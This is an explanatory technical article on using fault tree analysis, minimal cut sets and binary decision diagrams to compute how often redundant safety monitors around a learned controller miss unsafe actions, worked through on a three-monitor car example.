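# Calculating the failure probability of redundant safety monitors around a learned controller

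## The controller, its monitors and the question to be answered

A learned controller is a program that learns from data how to choose actions, whereas an older controller follows rules that an engineer wrote. Examples include a neural network that steers a car and a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools. Engineers cannot yet prove that such a program will always act safely, so they often place several monitors around it. Each monitor watches the controller or its surroundings and raises an alarm when something looks dangerous. The alarm hands control to a simpler device, such as an emergency brake. With several monitors, if one misses a danger, another may still prevent an accident.

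The quantity to calculate is the probability that an unsafe action gets past the monitors. Reliability engineers estimate such probabilities with fault tree analysis, a method that Bell Laboratories devised in 1962 for the Minuteman missile's launch control system and that nuclear and aviation engineers later adopted. The analyst lists the combinations of component failures that cause the accident, assigns each failure a probability, and calculates the probability of the accident from these. A computer can do the last step exactly, often using a decision diagram, which is a compact graph of the logic. The result will still be wrong if the premises are wrong, and with learned components the premises need more care than the calculation.

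### Simplex and runtime assurance

The usual way to connect a controller, its monitors and a fallback is the Simplex architecture, which began as a way to update software in plants that could not afford to stop. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes factories and defence systems that kept outdated computers because one faulty update could halt everything. The standard protection was to run copies of the same program on several computers and act on the majority of the outputs. This does not protect against a design error, since every copy contains the same error. Voting also makes updates awkward, because a new version has no effect until it runs on a majority of the computers, and at that point a bug in it takes the system down. The paper instead proposes redundancy between parts that differ in design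 and even in output, provided that each part meets the same safety requirements. One of its everyday examples is the oxygen mask in an airliner, which works differently from the pressurised cabin but also keeps the passengers alive.

Crenshaw's dissertation (2008) describes the Simplex architecture as a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) lists three parts: a high-performance controller with no guarantee of safety, a safe controller that typically does little more than halt the machine or hold it steady, and a safety monitor that decides which controller is in charge. The Neural Simplex Architecture of Phan and colleagues extended the design to learned controllers. It used a neural network as the high-performance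 controller and kept a verified controller as the backup (*Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, 2026). *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) then replaced the requirement to prove the backup safe in advance with checks during operation.

Runtime assurance is the broader and more recent name. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use it for any mechanism that lets the main controller's commands pass while they are safe and changes or replaces them when they are not. In their leading example, the main controller is a human. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona and his F-16 went into a dive. An automatic system for avoiding ground collisions detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet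 above the ground. Such a mechanism suits neural networks because it doesn't depend on how the main controller works. Engineers verify the monitor, the switch and the fallback, and that work gets no harder when the network grows or is retrained. Hobbs and colleagues warn that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, describe the principle as a separation of capability from authority, in which the learned controller proposes actions that take effect only while the conditions the monitor checks still hold. They distinguish switching, which hands the machine over to the safe controller, from shielding, which rejects or alters a single action and leaves the learned controller in place.

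The fallback is often the weak point. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, observe that a vehicle that navigates by camera rarely has a simple backup controller, because the backup would also need machine learning to interpret the images. In practice the system either hands control to a human driver, who may react too slowly, or brakes hard, which is not always safe on a motorway.

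### What the monitors check

Input checks test whether the controller's current input resembles its training data. Some use ordinary image statistics, for instance to find water droplets on a lens. Others use an auto-encoder, a network trained to compress an image and rebuild it, and raise an alarm when the rebuilt image differs too much from the original. These checks are limited because, as Ferreira and colleagues stress, some unfamiliar inputs are harmless and the network still makes mistakes on some familiar ones.

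Output checks test the output of the controller or its perception network. He, Schumann and Yu, in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (2022), monitored a network that estimates from camera images how far a taxiing aircraft is from the runway centre line. One of their checks requires the estimate to stay within a fixed range. Another raises an alarm if a heading error of more than ten degrees lasts longer than about ten seconds. Output checks can also test consistency over time. For example, a pedestrian who keeps appearing and disappearing between video frames points to a fault in the detector.

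A physical safety check ignores the network and tests whether the machine can still avoid harm. The simplest compares the braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle. Hobbs and colleagues consider a vehicle heading straight for a wall at speed v from distance d, in units where full braking slows it by 1 per second. It can stop in time only if v² ≤ 2d. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles an hour can no longer avoid a crash, so the monitor has to raise its alarm by the last moment when full braking would still prevent one. For more complicated machines, the equivalent check is reachability analysis, which estimates every state the machine could get into from its current one. Nesti and colleagues consider that this takes too much computation for some real-time systems. For their own rover they chose a safety envelope, a set of limits on quantities such as speed and distance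 from obstacles.

Learned judges are models that assess another model. In robotics, researchers have trained networks to predict from camera images when a perception system is about to fail, in one case by learning from earlier moments when a self-driving car had given up control. For a language model that acts through tools, there is usually no physical quantity to check, such as braking distance, so the monitor has to judge what the action means. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a gate that relies on such judgements in cloud computing, where a change to the infrastructure proposed by an AI agent must pass an admission procedure before it runs. The gate can enforce the procedure strictly, but the verdict on whether the change is a mistake is still probabilistic and depends on how well it is calibrated.

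The literature does not give a typical error rate for each kind of monitor, at least for monitors of machine-learned perception. Ferreira and colleagues found that evaluation methods differ and results conflict, and an earlier study by Ferreira got poor results from several methods that had done well in their original papers.

### Scenarios, demands and failures

A scenario is one use of the system, such as one driving situation or one action that an agent proposes. A demand is a scenario in which the controller proposes an unsafe action. A monitor misses a demand if it raises no alarm, and its miss rate is the probability of a miss given a demand. Coverage is the fraction of demands on which the monitoring, with its switch and fallback, prevents the harm. A false alarm is an alarm in a scenario where the controller proposes a safe action.

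The phrase "given a demand" matters when using published figures. Studies of perception monitors commonly report a false negative rate, the proportion of the network's errors that the monitor fails to catch. Many of those errors would have harmed nobody. A car that mistakes a tree for a street lamp may drive no differently, while a car that overlooks a pedestrian may not stop. A monitor can therefore have a low false negative rate and a high miss rate, or the reverse.

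False alarms reduce safety as well as convenience. During the development of the F-16 system, one pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off, and they would then lose its protection. The system's designers ranked the requirement to prevent collisions below the requirements to do no harm and not to interfere.

Fault tree analysis adds three terms. The top event is the system failure whose probability the analyst wants to compute. Basic events are the component failures that the model does not break down further. The structure function takes a value for each basic event, 1 if it has happened and 0 if it has not, and returns 1 exactly when the top event occurs. Dang, Peterseim and colleagues (2025), in *Fuzzy Fault Trees*, give a small example about a road trip that fails if the phone fails and the car fails too, where the car fails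 if its engine or its battery does. The structure function is

phone AND (engine OR battery).

If the phone fails with probability 0.8, the engine with probability 0.1 and the battery with probability 0.4, then the car fails with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.46, and the trip fails with probability 0.8 × 0.46 = 0.368. A fault tree has only one top event, so an analyst who also wants the probability of a needless emergency stop has to draw a second tree.

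Most monitoring systems combine three basic structures. In the examples below, every monitor has a miss rate of 0.1 and the components fail independently, so the failure of one does not change the failure probability of the others.

In a series structure, every part has to work. A single monitor and a brake that fails once in a thousand demands form a series. The harm occurs if the monitor misses or the brake fails, which has probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.999 = 0.1009. Coverage is the remaining 0.8991.

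A parallel structure works as long as one of its parts works. If either of two monitors can trigger the brake, the alarm fails only when both monitors miss, which has probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

A k-out-of-n structure needs at least k working parts out of n. Suppose the brake acts when at least two of three monitors raise an alarm. The alarm then fails if exactly two monitors miss, which can happen in three ways, or if all three miss, so the failure probability is 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.028. It is easy to confuse k, which counts the alarms needed, with the number of misses that cause failure. A 2-out-of-3 alarm fails as soon as two monitors miss, while a 1-out-of-3 alarm, which is a parallel structure, fails only when all three miss.

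### A car with three monitors

The example is a car with a learned controller and three monitors that share one switch and braking fallback. The top event is that the controller proposes an unsafe action and nothing stops it. The numbers are invented for easy arithmetic and do not describe a real vehicle.

| Basic event | Meaning | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| C | The controller proposes an unsafe action | 0.01 per scenario |
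| M1, M2, M3 | Monitor 1, 2 or 3 misses the unsafe action | 0.1 each, given a demand |
| S | The shared switch and braking fallback fails | 0.001, given a demand |

The designer can choose between two alarm rules. The car brakes as soon as any monitor trips under the 1-out-of-3 alarm, but only once at least two have tripped under the 2-out-of-3 alarm. In a million scenarios, the controller produces 10,000 demands on average. If the monitors fail independently, the 1-out-of-3 alarm misses 10 of these and the 2-out-of-3 alarm misses 280, not counting brake failures.

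The 2-out-of-3 alarm does worse on these figures, but it raises fewer false alarms in the other 990,000 scenarios. Suppose, for this comparison only, that each monitor raises a false alarm in one safe scenario out of a hundred, again independently. The 1-out-of-3 alarm then brakes needlessly about 29,400 times and the 2-out-of-3 alarm about 300 times. Which rule is better depends on how dangerous a needless stop is, and for a car in fast traffic the answer is not obvious.

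The case for redundancy rests on multiplying the monitors' miss rates. One monitor misses one demand in ten. Three monitors, any of which can trigger the brake, miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in a thousand. To do as well with a single monitor, the designer would have to cut its miss rate by a factor of a hundred, which may be impossible at any price. Adding two monitors of the same mediocre quality seems to achieve the same improvement for just the price of those monitors. On this reasoning, a fourth would reduce the miss rate by another factor of ten.

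Two questions need an answer before anyone relies on such a figure. The first is whether the structure function contains every combination of failures that lets the unsafe action through. The calculation for the fourth monitor is incomplete because it leaves out S. All the alarms pass through the same switch and the same brake, which fail on one demand in a thousand however many monitors the car has. With S included, the fourth monitor lowers the probability of harm on a demand from about 0.002 to about 0.0011, which is a factor of less than two instead of ten.

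The other question is whether we can multiply the numbers at all. We can safely multiply by the 0.01 for C, since the other probabilities are already conditional on a demand, provided that they describe the unsafe actions this particular controller proposes. Multiplying the three miss rates together is harder to justify, because it requires the monitors to miss independently of one another. Dang and colleagues call independence of the basic events a standard assumption in fault tree analysis, on the ground that the tree's AND and OR gates capture all the dependencies. That is true only if the analyst has included every dependency. Fog could make all three monitors miss the same demands, and the tree accounts for this only if the analyst has included the fog. Whether real monitors fail together has to be measured, but the example shows how large the error could be. If all three miss the same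 tenth of the demands, the probability that they all miss is 0.1, a hundred times the product, and the second and third monitors add no protection.

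## Writing down which combinations of failures cause harm

If the structure function leaves out a combination of failures that causes harm, the calculated probability is too low, however exact the calculation. Engineers guard against this by building the function from the harm back to its causes and then comparing the result with the design.

### From the top event back to the components

The analyst first defines the top event and the scenario. The car's top event, an unsafe action that nothing stops, is specific enough, whereas "the monitoring fails" could mean either a missed danger or a needless stop. The scenario is one driving situation, so the probability is per situation. Reading the figure for C as a rate per hour or per mile will give a wrong answer even if the tree is correct.

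The analyst next asks what must have happened immediately before each event. An unsafe action takes effect only if the controller proposed it and the car did not brake. The car did not brake because the switch or the brake failed, or because the switch received too few alarms. It received too few alarms because too many monitors missed the unsafe action. The analyst stops at a component whose failure probability can be estimated as a whole, and that failure becomes a basic event.

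Each answer becomes a gate. If all the causes have to occur together, the gate is an AND, and if any one of them is enough, it is an OR. A k-out-of-n alarm needs a voting gate. The alarm fails when at least n − k + 1 monitors miss, so the 2-out-of-3 alarm fails when at least two do. Written out, that gate is

(M1 AND M2) OR (M1 AND M3) OR (M2 AND M3).

The written-out form grows quickly. An alarm that needs six of ten monitors fails when five miss, and there are 252 ways to choose five monitors out of ten.

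A component that several branches depend on gets one variable, which the analyst repeats wherever the component appears. Finding these components takes care, because monitors are mostly software and a software diagram does not show which computer runs which program. Weiss, Younessi and Steinhorst (2023), in *Reliability Analysis of Gracefully Degrading Automotive Systems*, note that cars often contain more than 100 electronic control units, small computers for functions such as the chassis or the infotainment, and that the industry is now moving the software onto a few powerful computers. If three monitors run on the same computer, they all stop sending signals when it fails. Unless the switch treats a missing signal as an alarm, the tree needs one variable for that computer under all three monitors.

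In the system that Weiss and colleagues study, a critical program has an active copy on one control unit and a passive copy on another. The passive copy starts if the first unit fails. A monitor with such a backup is lost only when both units fail, so the fault tree has an AND gate over two hardware variables. Messages between programs also need backups. Two programs with two copies each can pair up in four ways, so the system keeps one message route active and three in reserve.

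The passive copies need little extra computing capacity because the system shuts down non-critical programs when it needs room for them. Weiss and colleagues found that, in a scenario with a balanced mix of critical and non-critical programs, this cut the overhead of redundancy by 80% compared with running every backup all the time, but made the non-critical programs less reliable. If a monitor is classed as non-critical, a fault in a computer on which it never ran can cause the system to shut it down. Programs are also assigned to computers while the car is in use, so a fault tree that is right for one placement may be wrong for the next.

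### The minimal cut sets of the car

For the 2-out-of-3 alarm, these steps give the structure function

C AND (at least two of M1, M2, M3, OR S).

Multiplying out the bracket gives four minimal cut sets: {C, S}, {C, M1, M2}, {C, M1, M3} and {C, M2, M3}. The five basic events can occur in 32 combinations, of which 12 cause the top event. Four of the 12 are the minimal cut sets, and each of the other eight contains at least one of those sets plus unnecessary events, as {C, M1, M2, M3} does. The four sets describe the whole function because it uses only AND and OR, so a further failure can never prevent the harm.

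The 1-out-of-3 alarm has the function C AND ((M1 AND M2 AND M3) OR S) and only two minimal cut sets, {C, S} and {C, M1, M2, M3}.

The analyst now checks each set against the design, first with every component in the set failed and then with one of them restored. For {C, M1, M2} under the 2-out-of-3 rule, only monitor 3 raises an alarm, and the car does not brake because braking requires two. If monitor 2 is restored, there are two alarms and the car brakes. If the harm does not occur when every component in a set has failed, either a gate is wrong or the design contains a protection that is missing from the tree. If restoring one component does not prevent the harm, the set was not minimal.

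This check cannot find a combination that is missing from the list. To find one, the analyst has to start from each part in the design and each recorded accident or near miss, and look for the cut set that accounts for it.

Short cut sets deserve attention first, but a longer one can be more likely. Given a demand, S has probability 0.001, whereas M1 and M2 occur together with probability 0.01 if they are independent. With the 2-out-of-3 alarm, a better brake would therefore make the car only slightly safer.

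### A separate function for false alarms

The analyst cannot obtain the function for needless stops by negating the function for missed dangers. NOT M1 means that monitor 1 raised an alarm on a demand, which is what it should do. False alarms need their own basic events, F1, F2 and F3, one for each monitor. In a safe scenario, the car with the 2-out-of-3 alarm stops needlessly if

(at least two of F1, F2, F3) AND NOT S,

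because a broken switch or brake also prevents an unwanted stop. The NOT is inconvenient, since minimal cut sets no longer describe the function completely. If S is as rare in safe scenarios as it is on demands, dropping it overstates the number of needless stops by only about a tenth of a per cent. What remains is a function of AND and OR alone.

| Top event | Minimal cut sets, 1-out-of-3 alarm | Minimal cut sets, 2-out-of-3 alarm |
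|---|---|---|
| An unsafe action gets through | {C, S}, {C, M1, M2, M3} | {C, S}, {C, M1, M2}, {C, M1, M3}, {C, M2, M3} |
| The car stops needlessly in a safe scenario | {F1}, {F2}, {F3} | {F1, F2}, {F1, F3}, {F2, F3} |

Under the 1-out-of-3 alarm, a danger gets through only if all three monitors miss it, but one false alarm is enough to stop the car. Under the 2-out-of-3 alarm, two misses let a danger through, and two false alarms are needed to stop the car.

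### Mistakes and their symptoms

That coincidence hides the common error of reversing the vote. An analyst who reads "2-out-of-3 alarm" as "fails when two out of three miss" gets the right tree by luck. The same reading of "1-out-of-3 alarm" gives a system that fails as soon as one monitor misses. The minimal cut sets then include {C, M1}, and the monitors fail on a demand with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271 instead of 0.001. The error is recognizable because each added monitor raises the calculated failure probability, even though any one of them could trigger the brake. Testing the model only on the 2-out-of-3 case will not reveal it.

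Giving a shared sensor two variables makes the system look safer than it is. Suppose monitors 1 and 2 use the same camera, and let K be the event that the camera fails and both of them miss. Under the 2-out-of-3 alarm, K alone is enough to prevent an alarm, so {C, K} joins the four minimal cut sets above. If the analyst instead draws one camera under each monitor and calls their failures K1 and K2, {C, K} is replaced by {C, K1, K2} and four mixed sets such as {C, K1, M3}, giving nine minimal cut sets instead of five. The analyst can spot the mistake by looking for a set that names the same physical part twice. If the camera fails once in a thousand demands, the computer would put the probability that "both" cameras fail at one in a million instead of one in a thousand.

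If the fault tree omits the switch, as it did in the first calculation for a fourth monitor, no minimal cut set contains a part that every alarm passes through.

The last mistake is to assume that the fallback can always help. S covers only a switch or a brake that does not respond. Even if the brake works, the car may already be too close to stop, or stopping in fast traffic may cause the accident. To cover these cases, an analyst can add a basic event U, that no safe fallback action exists when the alarm comes, which gives another minimal cut set, {C, U}. If the monitors raise the alarm in a test run, the brake engages and the car still crashes, that is a sign that U is missing, because no other cut set accounts for such a run. The running example leaves U out and so assumes that a timely stop is always possible.

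### Extracting the function from a model of the architecture

Katoen and Stoelinga, in *Boosting Fault Tree Analysis by Formal Methods*, call the analysis of fault trees a main bottleneck because it takes manual work and scales poorly to large systems. Engineers can instead describe the architecture once and have a program find the cut sets. Bozzano, Cimatti and Mattarei (2013), in *Automated Analysis of Reliability Architectures*, did this for triple modular redundancy, in which a voter follows the majority of three identical modules. This design was used in the computers of the Saturn launch vehicle and later in the Boeing 777's flight computer. The program reproduced all the results that earlier researchers had derived by hand for chains of such modules, and also covered new cases, such as modules with different failure probabilities and stages with two voters.

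The slides of a talk by Bozzano, Cimatti and Mattarei (2013), *Automated Analysis of Reliability Architecture*, set out the steps. The engineer draws the architecture as blocks and describes each block by an uninterpreted function, which means the analysis assumes only that equal inputs give equal outputs. The method doesn't depend on what the block computes, so it suits a neural network, whose behaviour is hard to write down as a formula.

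Each block then gets a second, faulty behaviour, which can produce any output, and a selector that switches the block to this behaviour when its fault variable is 1. The program feeds the same inputs to this extended system and to a copy that never fails. A set of faults is a cut set if the two outputs differ for some input. A solver finds one such set, excludes it from the search and looks for another, until none is left.

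For the car, the correct output of every monitor on a demand is an alarm, so a miss is a deviation from the fault-free copy. The talk works through a system of three modules and one voter, which has the same logic as three monitors and a shared switch under the 2-out-of-3 rule. From the fault tree the program builds a binary decision diagram and reads off the probability of failure as a formula. With each name standing for the probability of its event, that formula is

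S + (1 − S) × M1 × M2 + (1 − S) × M1 × (1 − M2) × M3 + (1 − S) × (1 − M1) × M2 × M3.

Only C is missing. The terms cannot occur together, which is why the formula simply adds them.

The words "some input" make the result pessimistic, because a set of faults that changes the output for one input in a million counts the same as one that changes it for every input. If the engineer enters the probability that each block is faulty, the formula therefore gives an upper estimate of how often the output is wrong. Using miss rates per demand avoids this pessimism, since a miss is by definition a wrong output on that demand.

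The original search became difficult beyond about ten stages. In *Efficient Analysis of Reliability Architectures via Predicate Abstraction*, Bozzano, Cimatti and Mattarei (2013) removed most of the difficulty by noticing that the analysis usually depends only on whether a signal equals its fault-free value, rather than on the value itself. Predicate abstraction replaces every block with a small Boolean block that records only this. The program analyzes the small blocks separately and then connects them. They proved that the method finds exactly the right cut sets for a wide class of architectures and reported speed-ups of several orders of magnitude. According to the slides, it could handle systems of more than 140 modules.

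### Architectures with loops

Some architectures contain loops, and tracing back from the top event then never ends. *Efficient Analysis of Cyclic Redundancy Architectures via Boolean Fault Propagation*, by Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, gives an example with three controls. The ground control fails when both the hydraulic and the electric control have failed, but a hydraulic failure can also cause an electric failure, and vice versa. Either failure is therefore enough, because it causes the other one step later and the ground control fails at the step after that. The minimal cut sets are the three single failures, although the AND gate considered alone would give the hydraulic and electric failures together as a cut set.

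The later method of Bozzano and colleagues works with true and false values from the start. A module can fail if any of its inputs has failed, and a majority voter can fail if more than half of its inputs have. They prove that these two rules produce the same cut sets as comparing a faulty copy with a fault-free one. One direction holds because a module that works as designed cannot change its output unless some input changes. For the converse, they construct a worst case in which every signal is normally 0 and every module outputs 1 as soon as any of its inputs is 1, so an error that could spread in any version of the system spreads in this one.

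Each program had one hour and 16 GB of memory per system. For systems with loops, the program used for comparison was a model checker, which explores all possible sequences of states. For systems without loops, it was one based on predicate abstraction.

| Architecture | Sizes | Result of the Boolean method |
|---|---|---|
| Ladder, with a moderate number of loops | Lengths 1 to 100, up to 1,200 signals | Solved every system |
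| Radiator, with a large number of loops | Lengths 1 to 50, up to 600 signals | Faster than the model checker, but scaled poorly with two or three voters per module |
| Random, with loops | 250 systems of 1 to 150 modules | Solved 59 that the model checker could not; neither solved 66 |
| Chains and rectangles without loops | Lengths 1 to 200 | Up to several orders of magnitude faster than predicate abstraction |

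A car with three monitors is a tiny system by these standards. In the comparison without loops, most of the gain came from listing the cut sets with a satisfiability solver instead of a decision diagram. An engineer who wants a probability still has to build a diagram from that list or evaluate it some other way.

The method's conditions limit its use with learned monitors more than its speed does. It covers only majority voters with an odd number of inputs, which includes the 2-out-of-3 alarm but not the 1-out-of-3 alarm. It also requires that all inputs to a voter agree when nothing is faulty. Monitors of different designs often disagree, so the model fits them only if it counts every miss as a fault. Bozzano and colleagues leave common causes of failure to future work.

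### A safety layer that uses the learned layer's outputs

The structure function is harder to write when a monitor depends on the controller it checks. Certification standards for cars and aircraft prohibit this dependence. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) works out when a designer could allow it without losing a safety guarantee.

The analysis starts from an earlier design called Perception Simplex. A learned layer drives the car, and a separate safety layer looks for obstacles with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances by laser. The safety layer uses a geometric algorithm, so engineers can prove when it works. It detects every obstacle whose height y at distance x satisfies y ≥ kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. This limit determines the maximum speed at which the car can still stop in time. Because the safety layer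 has no information about lanes, it may brake needlessly for an object that the car would have passed safely.

Synergistic Simplex gives the safety layer the lane boundaries that the learned layer has detected. The safety layer still brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, but it only releases the throttle for those in adjacent lanes and ignores all others.

Bansal and colleagues draw the software as a graph to find out how the spread of faults affects safety. An arrow runs from each function to every function that depends on it, and each arrow is labelled with the probability that a fault spreads along it. An ordinary fault tree is the special case in which all these probabilities are 1. The arrows may not form a loop, and every path must end at the same function, such as the planner.

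The lane detector counts as independent of the obstacle detector because no path of arrows leads from either to the other. Let a be the probability that a fault spreads from the lane detector to the planner, b the probability that one spreads from the obstacle detector to the planner, and c the probability that one spreads from the lane detector to the safety layer along the new arrow. The probability of a fault in the planner is then as follows.

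| Faulty function | Learned layer alone | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane detector only | a | a | a |
| Obstacle detector only | b | 0 | 0 |
| Both | a + b − ab | a | a + bc − abc |

The new arrow changes the bottom row but not the middle row, which is the one the guarantee concerns. With the invented values a = 0.2, b = 0.5 and c = 0.4, the probability is 0.6 for the learned layer alone, 0.2 for Perception Simplex and 0.36 for Synergistic Simplex.

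A list of minimal cut sets would not show the increase. In all three designs, a lane fault can cause harm by itself, for instance by letting the car drift into oncoming traffic. The lane fault is therefore a minimal cut set, and the combination of both faults contains it. The probability rises because a lane fault causes harm only some of the time, and the new arrow adds another way for it to do so. Bansal and colleagues describe the added risk as marginal and outside the guarantee of either design. Its size depends on how often both detectors are faulty at once, which they do not estimate.

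Their definition of independence rules out a path from one detector to the other but allows a common source, so two functions can be independent in the graph and still fail together most of the time. In their test system, one end-to-end network produces both the lane boundaries and the obstacle detections from the same camera and LiDAR data. Anything that corrupts those data could make both outputs wrong, and the error could pass from the lane detector into the safety layer.

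The obstacle detector depends on upstream functions, such as the software that prepares the sensor data. In Perception Simplex, a fault in one of these may disable the detector, but the safety layer still works and the probability of harm is 0. If the safety layer also used the prepared data, one fault could disable both. The probability of harm when both the upstream function and the detector are faulty would then be b times the probability that the fault spreads to the safety layer. Bansal and colleagues therefore prohibit upstream links.

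The running example shows the effect on the cut sets. Suppose monitor 3 uses images that the controller's own software has prepared, and let P be an error in the preparation that always leads to an unsafe action and to a miss by monitor 3. With the 2-out-of-3 alarm, the structure function becomes

(C OR P) AND (at least two of M1, M2, (M3 OR P), OR S).

The four minimal cut sets remain, and the preparation error adds three more: {P, S}, {P, M1} and {P, M2}. An unsafe action can now get past a working brake through the preparation error and one further miss, whereas before two monitors had to miss it independently.

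The remaining case is downstream functions, which depend on the obstacle detector. Feeding the output of one back to the safety layer would create a loop, which the analysis does not cover, so Bansal and colleagues exclude such links for now.

Information can also flow from the safety layer to the learned layer. When the safety layer rejects an action, it sends back the constraints that the action violated, such as the position of an obstacle, instead of braking at once. The learned layer then proposes a new action. If this action passes the check, the car carries it out. Otherwise, the safety layer takes over. Bansal and colleagues prove that the final action is always safe under three assumptions. The first is that the check never approves an unsafe action. The second is that the starting state belongs to a set of states in which the car always has a safe action that keeps it within the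 set. The third is that the safety software operates under the conditions for which its designers verified it.

For the car with three monitors, these assumptions set the probabilities of a miss, a failed brake and an impossible fallback to zero. The proof is sound, but an engineer who needs a probability has to estimate how often each assumption fails and add those failures back to the tree. The obstacle detector has more assumptions to account for, because the design also depends on no sensor failing and on all obstacles standing still or moving away from the car.

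Bansal and colleagues ran their experiments in simulation, in daylight and clear weather with no other traffic. They made the learned layer overlook a parked obstacle and ran each configuration ten times. With the obstacle in the car's own lane, the learned layer alone crashed every time and both protected designs stopped every time. With the obstacle in a neighbouring lane, nothing crashed, but Perception Simplex completed the route in only one run out of ten, compared with seven for Synergistic Simplex. In a separate test of the link back to the learned layer, run in a different simulator, the car got past the obstacle and finished in 29 of 39 runs. Synergistic Simplex therefore greatly reduced needless stops. Its possible downside did not appear in any of these runs, because the researchers assumed throughout that the lane detector was correct.

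## Compiling the logic into a decision diagram and computing the probability

Adding the probabilities of the four minimal cut sets overstates the probability of an accident for the 2-out-of-3 alarm, because the sets overlap. If all three monitors miss the same unsafe action, three of the sets occur at once, and the sum counts one accident three times. A binary decision diagram (BDD) avoids this by dividing the combinations of failures into mutually exclusive cases.

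### Splitting the function into cases

The division uses an identity called Shannon expansion. For any Boolean function f and any of its variables x,

f = (x AND f₁) OR ((NOT x) AND f₀),

where f₁ is f with x fixed at 1 and f₀ is f with x fixed at 0. A programmer would write the right-hand side as "if x then f₁ else f₀". The shorthand for this if-then-else operation is ite(x, f₁, f₀). Only one of the two halves can apply to a given combination of failures, so it is safe to add their probabilities.

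Expanding the car's structure function on C gives

ite(C, (at least two of M1, M2, M3) OR S, 0),

since no harm occurs without an unsafe action. Expanding the first branch on M1 gives

ite(M1, M2 OR M3 OR S, (M2 AND M3) OR S).

If monitor 1 misses, one more miss is enough to prevent braking, but if it raises an alarm, both of the others have to miss. The analyst then splits on M2, M3 and S in the same way until only the constants 0 and 1 remain. Moore's *Introduction to the OBDD Algorithm for the ATP Community* likewise describes an ordered BDD as a nested if-then-else expression that tests its variables in the same order along every branch.

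If the basic events are tested in the order C, M1, M2, M3, S, the full expression is a tree with 31 tests and 32 end points, one for each combination of events. To shrink the tree, the analyst keeps one copy of any two identical parts and points both branches to it. The analyst also deletes any test whose two branches lead to the same place, since its result makes no difference.

Every end point under C = 0 is 0, so the analyst deletes all 15 tests there. Under C = 1, the tree tests S eight times. Four of these tests come after two or three misses, when harm occurs whether or not the brake works, so the analyst deletes them too. The other four are identical and merge into one. The tree also tests M3 four times. Two of these tests come after two misses or two alarms, when the third monitor cannot change the outcome, so the analyst deletes them. The other two merge, which leaves six decision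 nodes in total.

| Decision node | Function still to be evaluated | If the event has occurred | If it has not |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | The whole structure function | Go to M1 | 0 |
| M1 | (At least two of M1, M2, M3) OR S | Go to M2, first node | Go to M2, second node |
| M2, first node (monitor 1 missed) | M2 OR M3 OR S | 1 | Go to M3 |
| M2, second node (monitor 1 raised an alarm) | (M2 AND M3) OR S | Go to M3 | Go to S |
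| M3 | M3 OR S | 1 | Go to S |
| S | S | 1 | 0 |

Once the variable order is fixed, the reduced diagram is the same however the analyst drew the fault tree and in whatever sequence the two rules were applied. Bryant proved in *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation* (1986) that every Boolean function has exactly one reduced diagram for a given order, and that any other diagram of the function in that order has more nodes.

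The proof begins with the constant functions. A reduced diagram of the constant 0 can only be the end point 0, because a decision node at the bottom would have both branches leading to 0, and the deletion rule would remove it. Now take a function that depends on at least one variable, and let x be the first of these in the order. Its reduced diagram must begin with x, since testing any earlier variable would make no difference. The two branches must lead to reduced diagrams of f₁ and f₀. These functions depend on fewer variables, so by induction their diagrams are unique, and there is only one way to join them.

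Programs start with a one-node diagram for each basic event and combine the diagrams gate by gate, which avoids building the full tree and then shrinking it. To combine two diagrams that begin with the same variable, a program combines their 1-branches, then their 0-branches, and joins the two results with a test of that variable. Rauzy's *Binary Decision Diagrams for Reliability Studies* describes two tables that make this efficient. One holds all the nodes created so far, so that the program never creates two nodes for the same function, and the other holds the results of earlier steps for reuse. By Bryant's analysis, the time needed to combine two diagrams is at most proportional to the product of their sizes.

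For the car, the voting gate alone gives four nodes: one for M1, two for M2 and one for M3. The OR with S replaces the end point 0 with a node for S, and the AND with C puts a node for C on top. Diagrams stay this small only for some functions and some variable orders.

### Evaluating the diagram

The calculation runs from the bottom of the diagram to the top. The value of a node is the probability that the harm occurs, given the branches that lead to that node. If p is the probability of the event that the node tests, then

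value = p × (value at the end of the 1-branch) + (1 − p) × (value at the end of the 0-branch).

| Decision node | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| S | 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0 | 0.001 |
| M3 | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.001 | 0.1009 |
| M2, monitor 1 missed | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1009 | 0.19081 |
| M2, monitor 1 raised an alarm | 0.1 × 0.1009 + 0.9 × 0.001 | 0.01099 |
| M1 | 0.1 × 0.19081 + 0.9 × 0.01099 | 0.028972 |
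| C | 0.01 × 0.028972 + 0.99 × 0 | 0.00028972 |

With the 2-out-of-3 alarm, an unsafe action therefore gets through in about 290 scenarios out of a million. The calculation is exact if the basic events are independent. It takes time proportional to the number of nodes, because a program computes each node's value once and reuses it, as with M3 here.

*Modelling complexity in system safety* (2025) sets out an equivalent method, which adds up the probabilities of all paths from the top node to the end point 1. The car's diagram has six such paths. Three contain two misses and together contribute 0.00028. In the other three, the brake fails after at most one miss, and these contribute 0.00000972. The formula that Bozzano and colleagues' program printed for three modules and a voter is also a sum over paths, taken from a diagram that tests S before the monitors.

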